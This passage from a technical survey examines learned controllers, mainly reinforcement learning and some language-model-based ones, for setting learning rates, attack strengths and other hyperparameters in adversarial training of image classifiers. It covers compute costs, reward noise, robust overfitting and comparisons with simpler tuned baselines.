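$$R=-\frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{s=2}^{S}\big(\log E_s-\log E_{s-1}\big)=\frac{\log E_1-\log E_S}{S-1}$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so only the first and last errors count, and the controller gains nothing from a temporary dip.

Daniel and colleagues learned the formula on small networks and half of MNIST, then applied it to larger networks on all of MNIST and on CIFAR-10. It reached a lower training error than the best fixed learning rate they tried, and the starting rate hardly mattered. But each result comes from a single run, and they didn't compare the formula with ordinary learning rate schedules. A formula learned for one optimiser also didn't transfer to another. Adriaensen and colleagues' later test, described above, was less favourable on CIFAR-10.

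### Rescaling the rate every ten updates

*Learning an Adaptive Learning Rate Schedule* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2019, a different group from the one behind A2) uses a controller that adjusts the learning rate many times per run. Every ten updates, the controller receives the training loss, the validation loss, two measures of how much the network's predictions vary, the mean and variance of the final layer's weights, and the current learning rate. It outputs a factor that multiplies the rate. Starting from 0.01, for example, factors of 1.2, 1.2 and 0.5 would give rates of 0.012, 0.0144 and 0.0072. Good learning rates can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so a relative change transfers more easily than an absolute value.

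A run of 1,000 updates contains 100 such decisions. PPO trains the controller to lower the validation loss at every step. Rewarding only the final loss worked less well.

The baseline was the best of 48 schedules that lower the learning rate by a fixed factor at regular intervals. The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small images of clothing.

| Dataset | Network | Best hand-written schedule (%) | Learned schedule (%) |
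|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Small convolutional | 91.02 | 92.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet | 91.88 | 91.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 67.59 | 67.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 73.95 | 81.81 |

The 8-point gain in the last row may have come from the controller raising the learning rate before lowering it, since none of the 48 baseline schedules can raise it. A hand-written schedule with a warm-up might have closed much of the gap.

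Xu and colleagues also applied the controllers trained on CIFAR-10 to Fashion-MNIST without further training. The controllers beat the transferred hand-written schedules by about half a point. The transferred ResNet controller scored 92.12%, slightly more than the one trained on Fashion-MNIST, so differences of 0.2 points probably mean little here.

### Successors, mostly language models

A few groups have continued with reinforcement learning. Subramanian, Ganapathiraman and El Gamal (2023), in *Learned Learning Rate Schedules for Deep Neural Network Training Using Reinforcement Learning*, also trained a PPO agent to produce schedules. *DYNAMIX* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the batch size, training a separate agent for each configuration over 20 episodes. van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers*, use a policy to choose which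 optimiser runs next and for how long. On unseen problems, the policy beat every optimiser in its portfolio except at the smallest budgets, but the problems were mathematical test functions, not neural networks.

Other recent controllers are language models, which need no practice runs. In *Interactive Training* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini reads the training log and doubles, halves or keeps the learning rate. It rescued a run whose initial rate was deliberately set too high. *AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 control of the learning rate, two kinds of regularisation and the weight of a secondary loss, with fixed limits on each change. On a small language model set up to overfit, the final validation loss was 0.90 with the controller and 1.97 without it. However, the loss in the uncontrolled run fell before it rose, so stopping early would have avoided some of the increase.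 Rao and Advani present the work as a feasibility test, not a comparison with specialised methods.

Simpler methods compete well with learned controllers. Henheik, Eimer and Lindauer (2025), in *Revisiting Learning Rate Control*, compared searches for a fixed rate, cosine schedules and optimisers that set their own rate. They left out dynamic configuration because it has no standard solver. No method was reliable on every task. On CIFAR-10, a default fixed rate finished within 0.06 points of the best method, while a 50-trial search with SMAC finished 0.61 points behind it. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) tunes the schedule by differentiating through the training run. Starting from a constant rate, it matches a grid search over standard CIFAR-10 schedules. A learned controller therefore has little room to improve on these methods in ordinary CIFAR-10 training. Adversarial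 training may leave more room, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### What changes under attack

In adversarial training, the loss depends on the attack as well as the weights. Daniel and colleagues' first statistic predicts how an update will change the loss on the current inputs. After the update, however, the attacker searches again. If δ was the worst change before the update, then

$$\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+\Delta\theta,\,x+\delta',\,y)\ \ge\ L(\theta+\Delta\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

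The network's next loss is therefore at least as high as its loss on the old adversarial example, so the prediction tends to be too optimistic. Danskin's theorem implies that the gap is negligible for tiny updates, but a learning rate controller has to evaluate large ones. The loss is also harder to interpret when a second controller adjusts the attack, because it can rise just from the attack becoming stronger. Deep reinforcement learning has a similar problem with moving targets, and *Dynamic Learning Rate for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a bandit to choose the learning rate in that setting.

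The reward also takes more computation to measure. A validation loss needs one forward pass per image, whereas robust accuracy under PGD-10 needs ten gradient computations first. If a controller acts after every ten updates of 1,000 images and scores itself on 10,000 validation images, the scoring takes nearly as much computation as the adversarial training. Using only 1,000 validation images cuts the scoring to a tenth, but a robust accuracy near 50% then has a standard error of about 1.6 points, as large as most of the gains in the previous sections. Reusing the same images for every measurement would reduce the noise in comparisons.

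Robust overfitting makes learning rate cuts harder to time, because robust accuracy peaks around the first cut and then declines. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) reports this for TRADES too. Rewarding a controller every few updates would encourage it to cut the rate early for the immediate gain. A reward based on training error could fail to reflect the later decline. A rate that helps against one kind of attacker also may not help against another.

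### The price of a clean error

The coefficient β in TRADES moves accuracy from clean images to attacked ones. With the reward wA_clean + (1 − w)A_robust, a larger β pays only if the gain in robust accuracy, divided by the loss in clean accuracy, exceeds w/(1 − w). Zhang and colleagues' measurements give these thresholds:

| Change in β | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Robust accuracy gained (points) | Pays if w is below |
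|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 4.3 | 18.2 | 0.81 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.66 |
| 2 to 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.41 |

Whoever sets w has in effect already chosen β from this list. The controller is meant to find the trade-off on a new dataset, where nobody knows these numbers in advance. A person still has to decide how heavily to penalise clean errors.

A controller could also improve the trade-off itself by changing β during training. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) does this by hand, with a small β early for accuracy and a larger one later for robustness. Measuring robustness would need care, because *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that smaller values of β make false robustness worse in TRADES.

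*DLC* (Ko and Choi, 2026) avoids a single score. Its controller, a language model, receives a list of image quality measurements and resets the loss weights of a network that restores damaged images. The controller's instructions are roughly to improve quality without severely degrading measurements that are already good. The trade-off remains, but it depends on how the language model interprets "severely" instead of on an explicit w.

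### Duesterwald's robustness surface

The share of adversarial examples in each batch works much like a loss weight. If a fraction r of the images are adversarial, the average loss gives weight r to adversarial images and 1 − r to clean ones. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, tested ten values of r from 0.1 to 1 with five values of the training ε. They trained each of the 50 combinations ten times, on MNIST and on SVHN. They always used PGD as the scoring attack, with ε fixed at 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

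Robust accuracy generally rose with both settings up to a point and then fell sharply, while clean accuracy tended to fall throughout. Duesterwald and colleagues attribute the sharp fall in robust accuracy to networks too small to learn from such strong attacks. The best region differed between datasets, and the SVHN surface had several separate peaks and valleys. The researchers conclude that no single pair of values suits every task.

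Some of the detail in these surfaces may not be real, because Duesterwald and colleagues tested only five values of ε and fitted smooth curves between the measured points.

They then searched for the most robust configuration whose clean accuracy stayed within a set distance b of ordinary training:

$$\text{maximise } A_{\text{robust}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad A_{\text{clean}}>A_{\text{clean}}^{\text{ordinary}}-b$$

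They tried grid search, random search and a form of Bayesian optimisation called TPE, none of which uses reinforcement learning. TPE usually needed the fewest trials, although random search did better when there were very few. All three came close to their best results within about 50 trials. These are the configurations that grid search found in 50:

| Dataset | Limit b (points) | Adversarial share | Training ε | Robust (%) | Clean (%) |
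|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 0.86 | 0.49 | 93.4 | 97.4 |
| MNIST | 1.6 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 92.7 | 98.0 |
| SVHN | None | 0.48 | 0.049 | 40.0 | 70.9 |
| SVHN | 14 | 0.22 | 0.032 | 38.3 | 85.6 |

On SVHN, the second configuration has 14.7 points more clean accuracy than the first and 1.7 points less robust accuracy, so a weighted reward would rank it higher once w exceeded about 0.10. A limit on lost accuracy is easier for a practitioner to state than a weight, and it can select configurations that no weighted sum would rank first. But choosing the limit is still a human judgement, and the search still measured robustness with a single PGD test.

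### A pipeline with fixed schedules

Mathieu Sinn, one of Duesterwald's co-authors, later helped to automate these choices without any search over them. Rawat, Sinn and Buesser (2021), in *Automated Robustness with Adversarial Training as a Post-Processing Step*, first run an evolutionary search for a network architecture with high ordinary accuracy. They then train the resulting network adversarially, with its own settings for that phase. Within a stage of T updates, the learning rate and the adversarial share at update t are

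$$\text{rate}=\text{rate}_0\,\gamma,\qquad \text{share}=0.5\,(1-\gamma),\qquad \gamma=\tfrac12\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\Big)$$

Within each stage, the learning rate falls towards zero as the share of adversarial images rises to one half. Midway through, the rate is half its starting value and a quarter of the images are adversarial. For images, the pipeline runs one stage at each ε of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 (out of 255). Rawat and colleagues introduced the gradual increases because training often collapsed when they started with a large share or a large ε. The sharp falls in Duesterwald and colleagues' surfaces may partly reflect the same instability, since they kept both the share and ε constant.

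On CIFAR-10, the pipeline reached 82.8% clean accuracy and 46.4% under PGD in about two days, including the architecture search. An earlier method that searched directly for robust architectures took about 14 days and reached a similar 46.3% under PGD, but its clean accuracy was higher, at 93.2%. On SVHN, the pipeline scored 58.6% under PGD with a budget of 8/255, compared with the 40.0% that Duesterwald and colleagues found using constant settings and a similar budget. The networks differ, so this comparison only suggests that gradual schedules may matter more than finding the best constants.

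Rawat and colleagues applied the same rules to 11 image datasets, with uneven results. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on SVHN but by 27 points on STL-10, and robust accuracy on Food101, a set of food photographs, was 6%. A controller that responded to each dataset might do better in such cases, and these fixed schedules would be a low-compute baseline for comparison.

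## What the search costs

Rawat and colleagues' fixed schedules set the learning rate and adversarial share without any trial runs, whereas a search has to train many networks before it finds good settings. The compute a search needs is the number of passes per update multiplied by the updates per run, the number of settings tried and the repeats of each setting.

### From one update to a whole search

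A pass is one forward and one backward computation through the target network for a batch of images. Ordinary training needs one pass per update. PGD-10 training needs 11, ten to find the adversarial examples and one to update the weights, and *SORA* gives the same count. Training time per epoch grows linearly with the number of attack steps, according to *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026). Xu and colleagues timed PGD on a WRN-34 network at 20 seconds for one step, 147 for ten and 288 for twenty, or about 14 seconds for each extra step.

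With 50,000 training images and batches of 128, an epoch has 391 updates. A run of 100 epochs therefore takes about 39,000 passes for ordinary training and 430,000 for PGD-10 training.

Jia and colleagues report 261 minutes for PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A search with 200 full runs would take 870 hours, or 36 days if the runs go one after another. It would yield 200 rewards, which isn't many for reinforcement learning. Daniel and colleagues' algorithm adjusts its distribution once every 20 runs, so it would make ten adjustments. The Hyp-RL controller trained on 145,800 recorded results, which would take 72 years to collect at 261 minutes each.

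Repeats add to this, because two runs with the same settings but different random seeds give different results. Suppose two settings differ by d points in true robust accuracy, and repeated runs of either one have a standard deviation of s. If the search averages n runs of each, the measured difference has a standard error of s√(2/n). For d to be at least twice the standard error,

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{8s^2}{d^2}$$

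Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained over 20 methods with the same network and settings, using three seeds each. The PGD-10 accuracy of one version of PGD training had a standard deviation of 0.34 points. Detecting a half-point difference would then take about four runs per setting, and the 870 hours would become 3,480. It's cheaper to repeat only the finalists. Three more runs for each of the ten best settings would add 130 hours. (Three seeds give only a rough estimate of s, so these figures are rough too.)

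The search also has to be repeated for new datasets, since Duesterwald and colleagues found that no single configuration suits them all. Settings that work on one network can also fail on another. In one of the *SORA* experiments, on the PathMNIST medical images, TRADES reached 48.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with a PreAct ResNet-18. With the very similar ResNet-18, it scored 18.64% on clean images and under every attack, with no variation between runs, apparently because it had learned to give every image the same label.

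### A grid of 19,208 configurations

Mendes and colleagues measured a large part of this search space in a 2023 study that they revised for a 2024 workshop. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 on SVHN and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, covering 19,208 configurations. This took about 50,000 GPU hours (hours of computation on one graphics processor), an average of 2.6 per configuration. The average is low partly because no run lasted more than 16 epochs. Runs on CIFAR-10 usually last 100 epochs or more, and the results may not carry over to runs of that length.

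Many of their runs had two phases, ordinary training on clean images followed by adversarial training. Each phase has a learning rate, momentum and batch size, and the study used two possible values for each. The grid has 320 configurations if both phases share these settings, or 2,560 if the settings can differ between phases.

Mendes and colleagues measured how much the error falls when the phases can differ:

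| Error to minimise | Average reduction, best shared against best separate settings | Largest reduction for any choice of first-phase settings |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9% | 80% |
| Adversarial | 5% | 43% |
| Mean of the two | 6% | 56% |

The maxima in the abstract, 80% and 43%, apply to someone who had already fixed the first-phase settings, perhaps badly, and then had to choose between reusing them and picking new ones. The averages are more relevant to someone who tunes properly either way. They are relative reductions, so cutting an adversarial error of 50% by 5% adds 2.5 points of robust accuracy, which is still more than most of the learned controllers gained.

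Some of the average reduction may be luck. The larger grid contains the smaller one, so its best result can't be worse. With noisy runs, the best of 2,560 would tend to beat the best of 320 even if the extra options were useless.

Practitioners may also get much of the benefit without searching the whole grid. In the ten cases with the largest reductions, the better models used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. Mendes and colleagues suggest that a network that already classifies clean images well needs only small adjustments to become robust. A practitioner could try reducing the learning rate and batch size in that phase first.

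### Cheap runs as stand-ins for expensive ones

Multi-fidelity search saves compute by testing most settings only roughly. HyperBand, a popular method, trains many settings briefly and continues training only the best. For example, it might train 16 settings for one epoch, then continue the best eight to two epochs, the best four to four epochs, the best two to eight epochs and the winner to 16. That takes 48 epochs in total, compared with 256 for training all 16 settings for 16 epochs each.

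Adversarial training offers a second way to make a run cheaper, which is to use fewer attack steps. Mendes and colleagues compared the training time of cheaper attacks with that of PGD-20 on ImageNet. The pass counts predict the largest savings fairly well:

| Training attack | Passes per update | Saving expected from passes | Largest measured saving | Median measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
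| FGSM | 2 | 90% | 83% | 54% |
| PGD-5 | 6 | 71% | 66% | 42% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 48% | 47% | 28% |

The median savings are smaller because many configurations spend part of the run on ordinary training or use some clean images in each batch.

A training run that uses less compute is useful only if it predicts the result of one that uses more. On ImageNet, the errors after training with FGSM, PGD-5 or PGD-10 all had correlations above 0.95 with the errors after PGD-20 training. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the correlations for PGD-5 and PGD-10 were always above 0.8 and usually above 0.9. The correlations for FGSM were also above 0.9 on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN they fell to about 0.7 with ε at 4/255 and as low as 0.53 with ε at 8/255. A correlation of 0.53 means that the FGSM results account for only 28% of the variation in the PGD-20 results. The weakest correlations were for adversarial error, which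 is the most important result to predict when searching for robust settings.

Even the high correlations may make the method look better than it is. They cover the whole grid, including settings that work badly with any attack, and low-compute and high-compute runs can easily agree on those. A search eventually has to rank the few best settings, where the two sets of rankings could differ much more.

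Mendes and colleagues then added the number of attack steps to taKG, a form of Bayesian optimisation. For each trial, taKG picks a configuration, a number of epochs and a number of attack steps, weighing what it expects to learn against the cost. The score was the equally weighted average of clean and adversarial error. The table shows how many times faster this version reached the final result of each rival:

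| Rival search | ImageNet | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| taKG, varying only epochs | 1.28 | 2.1 | about 1.5 |
| HyperBand | 1.97 | 3.7 | – |
| Bayesian optimisation with full runs | 2.45 | 5.4 | – |

The top row isolates the benefit of attacks that need less compute, so the saving from them is at most 2.1 times. The other rows also include the benefit of shorter runs or a better optimiser. Varying only the attack steps worked less well than varying only the epochs.

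The largest speed-up was on SVHN, even though FGSM predicted PGD-20 less well there than on the other datasets. taKG could also choose PGD-5 and PGD-10, which were much better predictors, and it could learn from the results how well each attack predicted PGD-20.

None of these searches used reinforcement learning, but a controller that makes one choice per run could take the same shortcut. Based on pass counts, 200 FGSM runs would take about 160 hours, compared with 870 for full runs. But a simple REINFORCE controller does not model how the rewards from FGSM runs differ from those of full runs, so it would optimise the FGSM reward as if it were the full-run reward and learn the settings that suit FGSM.

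FGSM training can also collapse and lose all robustness to PGD, although *Fast is better than free* (2020) found that starting each attack from a random point made it as effective as PGD training. Pan and Yao's results for that method were much less stable, with a standard deviation of 5 points in PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 across three seeds. By the formula above, detecting a half-point difference would take more than 800 runs per setting. FGSM may be a safer stand-in when fine-tuning a pretrained network, where *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found it about four times faster than PGD-7 and nearly as robust.

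### Controllers that learn within one run

LAS-AT and A2 avoid the 200 runs because they adjust the attack while a single target network trains. Jia and colleagues timed LAS-AT with a ResNet-18 at several update intervals for the strategy network:

| Target network updates per strategy update | Time (minutes) | PGD-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No strategy network | 261 | 53.15 |
| 60 | 333 | 53.85 |
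| 40 | 365 | 54.29 |
| 20 | 418 | 53.53 |
| 10 | 432 | 53.89 |
| 1 | 1,378 | 53.71 |

(One sentence in their paper defines the interval the other way round, but the times make sense only if a larger number means fewer strategy updates.)

With updates every 40 steps, the interval they adopted, the strategy network adds 104 minutes, or 40%, to training time. Updating it at every step makes training more than five times as long as the baseline and gives lower accuracy than updating it every 40. Each update needs a trial gradient step and another ten-step attack. Judging by the number of forward and backward passes, updating at every step should only about double the training time, so some other overhead must be large. Even with updates every 60 steps, training takes 72 minutes longer than the baseline, probably mostly because the strategy network runs on every image and attacks can take up to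 15 steps.

The 365 minutes don't include the runs that tuned the controller. Training with the five intervals in the table took 49 hours in total. Jia and colleagues also tried nine pairs of reward weights. If those runs used an interval of 40, the eight rejected pairs took another 49 hours, and the combined total is as much compute as 22 runs of plain PGD training. The tuning only needs to be done once if the same values work elsewhere, and they kept the same weights for their other experiments.

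A2 needs much less computation. Xu and colleagues measured 970 seconds per epoch when training a WRN-34 network with A2 and AWP, compared with 920 for AWP alone. Over 200 epochs, that adds less than three hours to a 51-hour run. The attacker has 7.9 million parameters, 17% as many as the target network, but it needs only one forward and one backward pass through all its cells per batch, while the target network needs one of each for every attack step.

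However, both methods choose only the attack. Tuning the learning rate or weight decay still requires a separate search, and each run in that search would take 5% longer with A2 or 40% longer with LAS-AT.

### Giving the baseline the same compute

No published comparison seems to give a reinforcement learning controller and a tuned baseline the same total compute. Jia and colleagues' main results for random search include accuracies but not training times. Some of their other results partly address this gap.

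The obvious way for a baseline to use 40% more compute is to run longer attacks. Going from 10 to 15 steps raises the passes per update from 11 to 16, or 45%. In Jia and colleagues' test with AWP, the longer attack raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.2 points, while LAS raised it by 1.3. So the extra compute in the final run doesn't explain LAS-AT's advantage.

Ten steps of A2 fool the network trained with TRADES and AWP about as often as 20 steps of PGD do, and take 158 seconds instead of 288. These times exclude the time A2 spent learning its attack. The comparison also doesn't show whether a network trained with 20-step PGD would be as robust as one trained with A2.

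The comparison looks worse for LAS-AT when the baseline also gets the compute used to tune the controller. Twenty-two extra runs would allow a decent search over weight decay, learning rate and batch size. Pang and colleagues found a difference of almost 6 points under AutoAttack by comparing only three values of weight decay, although the standard settings now include most of that gain.

Weight averaging adds even less training time. It keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses that average as the final network. With Pan and Yao's settings, the average covers roughly the last five epochs. It raised the accuracy of PGD training under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49% and added 1% to training time, though clean accuracy fell by 3 points. The 44.33% baseline is low, since Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% with a ResNet-18. Measured from 48.51%, the gain is about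 2 points, similar to what LAS-AT adds with 40% more time. Combining the two methods might give a larger gain, but Pan and Yao's benchmark doesn't test this because it includes no reinforcement learning controllers.

A practitioner could also choose a faster training method and use the compute saved for tuning. In the same benchmark, LIET, a single-step method, reached 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2,605 seconds, while PGD training with weight averaging took 7,027 seconds to reach 50.49%. But the saving disappears if the faster method needs three runs to find settings that work. *SORA* raises this objection to several fast methods. Its experiments keep SORA's own settings fixed and give each competing method the single best configuration reported in earlier work.

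SORA itself adapts the attack's step size with a formula instead of a controller. Let g be the loss gradient at the attack's random starting point and g′ the gradient at the adversarial example. Training computes both anyway. The formula uses a running average v of

$$\frac{\mathrm{sgn}(g)\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

and sets the maximum step size to α₀/(1 − v), up to a fixed cap. If the gradient has hardly changed, v is close to 1 and the steps can be large. If v falls to 0.5, the maximum is 2α₀. On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28 network, SORA reached 45.0% under AutoAttack, slightly less than the 45.3% of N-FGSM, which adds random noise and adapts nothing. On PathMNIST with a ResNet-18, the same SORA settings reached 38.9%, while N-FGSM reached 9.2%. PGD-10 training was still well ahead there, at 48.4%, but it needs more than five times as many passes per update.

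## Why the search is unstable

LAS-AT and A2 save compute by learning within a single training run, but the target network changes while they learn. Their rewards are also noisy, and an early choice may not affect robustness until much later.

### The target network keeps changing

Reinforcement learning is easiest when the same choice in the same state earns the same average reward throughout training. In adversarial training, that reward changes as the target network learns. An attack with ε at 4/255 may fool the network on an image in epoch 5 but fail on the same image in epoch 50. LAS-AT's strategy network receives only the image, so it has no input that could account for the change.

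A controller whose rewards drift has to discard old ones, which leaves it fewer to average. Suppose an option's average reward drifts by d per update, and single rewards have a standard deviation of s. An average of the last m rewards lags behind by about dm/2 and has a standard error of s/√m. With invented values of 0.001 for d and 0.5 for s, the sum of these two errors is smallest when m is about 63, where it is still about 0.09.

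The controller from Nie and colleagues should suffer less from this, because two of its four inputs are the target network's current probabilities. They found it needed only a few updates for every several hundred updates of the target network. However, it couldn't keep the training stable. On SVHN, their method got stuck at about 23% accuracy when it used full-size perturbations from the start, so they raised the perturbation size limit by hand over the first five epochs.

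A2's learned attacker took 10 to 20 epochs to become stable and effective when Xu and colleagues trained it against a fixed network. They consider this fast enough, but during adversarial training the target network changes with every batch.

### Noise in the REINFORCE updates

REINFORCE estimates are noisy even when the target network stands still, and the update that Jia and colleagues give for LAS-AT makes this worse because it has no baseline. Take the earlier invented rewards of −3.8 for a weak attack and −3.2 for a strong one, and suppose the strategy network gives each a probability of one half. For the strong attack's logit, the gradient estimate is R(1 − ½) if the algorithm draws the strong attack and R(0 − ½) if it draws the weak one:

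| Attack drawn | Without a baseline | With a baseline of −3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | −1.6 | +0.15 |
| Weak | +1.9 | +0.15 |
| Average | +0.15 | +0.15 |

Both columns have the same average, which correctly favours the strong attack. But without the baseline, a single estimate has a standard deviation of 1.75. Averaging over a batch of 128 images reduces that to about 0.15, which is as large as the signal, so roughly one update in six would go the wrong way. Real rewards also differ from image to image for reasons unrelated to the attack, and a constant baseline can't remove that noise.

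LAS-AT also draws three settings at once and gives them a shared reward. If a good ε is drawn with too few attack steps, the update makes both choices more likely or both less likely. Separating their effects takes many more draws.

### Late rewards and short-sighted ones

Late rewards make it hard to tell which choices mattered. Many algorithms also discount them, multiplying a reward that arrives t decisions later by γᵗ, where γ is a number such as 0.99. With one choice per epoch for 100 epochs, the first choice is still credited with 37% of the final reward. With a choice every ten updates, a run of 39,000 updates contains 3,900 choices, and the first is credited with only about 10⁻¹⁷ of the final reward. Setting γ to 1 removes the discount, but the total reward credited to each choice then includes the full noise from everything that follows it.

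LAS-AT scores each strategy after a single trial update, so its reward can't register any harm that takes several epochs to appear.

### Robust overfitting

The best-documented harm of this kind is robust overfitting, the late decline in robust test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the loss on adversarial training images keeps falling during the decline. Their results against ℓ∞ attacks, converted from error rates to accuracies, were:

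| Dataset | ε | Best during training (%) | End of training (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy with TRADES fell from 55.9% to 49.4%, a drop several times larger than the gains from any of the learned attack strategies.

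A search can choose a different setting depending on when in training it measures the reward. Rice and colleagues tried two penalties on large weights, each at its best strength. With an ℓ2 penalty (ordinary weight decay), robust accuracy peaked at 53.6% and ended at 44.8%. With an ℓ1 penalty, it peaked at 51.4% and ended at 47.0%. A search would therefore choose ℓ1 if it scored the final network and ℓ2 if it scored the best checkpoint, by 2.2 points in either case.

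Rice and colleagues could not find a setting that eliminated overfitting. Smoother learning rate schedules still overfitted and reached lower peak accuracy. Larger networks were more robust, but their robustness also declined during training. Data augmentation reduced the drop but did not beat early stopping. Extra unlabelled data was the exception, raising the best accuracy to 59.8%, but accuracy then fluctuated so much between epochs that early stopping was still necessary.

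Early stopping can use held-out training images instead of the test set. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. It scored 53.1% on the test set, where the best checkpoint scored 53.3%. Attacking 1,000 images after every epoch adds only about 2% to the computation needed to attack 50,000 training images, so it is practical within a search. The search should score the chosen checkpoint on different images, though, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

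Later results from Xu and colleagues show that a learned attacker doesn't cure robust overfitting. They report accuracy under PGD-20 for a PreAct ResNet-18 at its best epoch and at the last of 200:

| Method | SVHN best (%) | SVHN last (%) | CIFAR-100 best (%) | CIFAR-100 last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 53.36 | 44.49 | 27.22 | 20.82 |
| with A2 | 56.76 | 44.75 | 28.14 | 20.28 |
| AWP | 59.12 | 55.87 | 30.71 | 30.28 |
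| with A2 | 61.42 | 58.45 | 31.36 | 30.73 |

With plain PGD training on SVHN, A2's lead shrinks from 3.4 points at the best epoch to 0.3 at the last. On CIFAR-100, A2 goes from 0.9 points ahead to 0.5 behind. With AWP, accuracy declines much less between those epochs, and A2 keeps most or all of its lead. A controller would therefore get a more consistent reward if the target network trained with AWP.

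### Failures on a simple benchmark

Two studies have traced how reinforcement learning controllers fail when they adjust an algorithm's settings during a run. Both used OneMax, a simple benchmark with no attacker or second learning network, rather than adversarial training. The algorithm must find a hidden string of n bits, and each guess is scored by how many bits are correct. In each round the algorithm tries about 2λ variations on its best guess so far. The controller observes only the current score and sets λ. Theorists have derived a good policy for setting λ, which can be compared with the controller's policy.

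In the first study, *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a variant of DQN. The reward for each round was the improvement in the score minus the number of guesses. This worked for 50-bit strings, but with 100 bits the controller found good policies early, then lost them and ended up choosing λ = 1 almost everywhere. That choice has the smallest immediate penalty but makes slow progress.

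Dividing the reward by n produced better policies, but the controller didn't keep them as training continued. For 100 bits, 29% of the policies saved during training performed about as well as the theorists' policy. The share was 18% in the second half of training and 9% in the last quarter. For 200 and 300 bits, it was zero throughout. Making the controller act at random more often hardly helped.

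Subtracting a constant from every reward did help. DQN chooses the action with the highest estimated value. If rewards are lower than its initial estimates, every action it tries soon looks worse than the untried ones, so it keeps exploring. For 100 bits, subtracting 3 reduced the average number of guesses from 644 to 542, while adding 3 raised it to 681. The theorists' policy, rounded to the same list of options, averaged 593, and the best known policy averaged 531.

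Exploration may be only part of the explanation. A constant penalty per round also lowers the total reward of long runs, which directly favours a larger λ. Either way, the same fix wouldn't work for LAS-AT, because subtracting a constant from every reward there would only act as a REINFORCE baseline.

In the second study, Nguyen and colleagues traced part of the failure to discounting. With γ at 0.99, a controller's effective horizon is about 100 rounds, but a good run on 100 bits takes about 150. Setting γ to 1 reduced DQN's average guesses per bit from 6.44 to 5.50 for 100 bits and from 8.62 to 6.03 for 300 bits, and both results beat the theorists' policy. Subtracting a constant b also works on its own, but combining it with γ = 1 made learning far less steady. The subtraction shifts the estimated values by up to b/(1 − γ), which is 100b when γ is 0.99 and has no limit when γ is 1.

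PPO, which builds on REINFORCE, did not benefit in the same way. Removing the discount made the variance of its total rewards grow steeply with the length of the run, and four times as much training didn't help either. Nguyen and colleagues then spent about a week tuning seven of PPO's settings. Learning became steadier, but the best policy for 100 bits got worse, needing 6.62 guesses per bit instead of 6.40. A smooth learning curve is therefore weak evidence that a controller has learned anything useful.

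When DQN worked, it learned quickly. On 500-bit problems, it overtook the theorists' policy after 30,000 steps, while a black-box tuner needed two billion. These figures are not a basis for predicting how often a controller would fail in adversarial training. But rewards also come late in adversarial training, and the network being trained keeps changing, so there is little reason to expect controllers to be more stable there.

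### Settings for the controller itself

A controller sets some values automatically but introduces settings of its own. The controller used by Nie and colleagues chooses only one number per image, but they list nine settings for SAC alone, such as its learning rate and the size of its networks. They also had to choose the target band, the maximum number of attempts, the 90% threshold for retraining and the reward P for landing in the band.

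Training is very sensitive to the value of P. With ten attempts per image, Nie and colleagues calculate that P must be at least about 7.3 for a late success to earn a positive total. Smaller values led to a higher final hit rate, and moderately larger ones sped up learning. Extreme values ruin the training, possibly because a very large P makes SAC's bonus for randomness negligible.

LAS-AT needs an update interval, two reward weights, a range for each attack setting and a learning rate for the strategy network. Jia and colleagues set that learning rate to 0.001, the same value that lowered ASTrA's accuracy under AutoAttack by about 3 points. A learning rate that works for one controller can therefore work poorly for a similar one.

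Jia and colleagues chose the update interval by comparing robust accuracy on test images. An interval of 40 scored highest, beating the average of the five intervals by 0.44 points under PGD-10. Pan and Yao measured a standard deviation of 0.34 points between seeds. With that much variation, the best of five equally good settings would beat the average of the five by about 0.40 points, so the apparent advantage of 40 is about what chance alone would produce.

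A2 is less sensitive. Its main setting is the largest step size a cell can use. Under ten steps of A2, a fixed network trained with TRADES and AWP had an accuracy of 59.67% with this setting at 2/255 and 59.53% at 8/255. Varying the attacker's learning rate a hundredfold changed accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. However, the larger step size made the attacker's training fluctuate more, and Xu and colleagues ran these tests on networks that were no longer learning.

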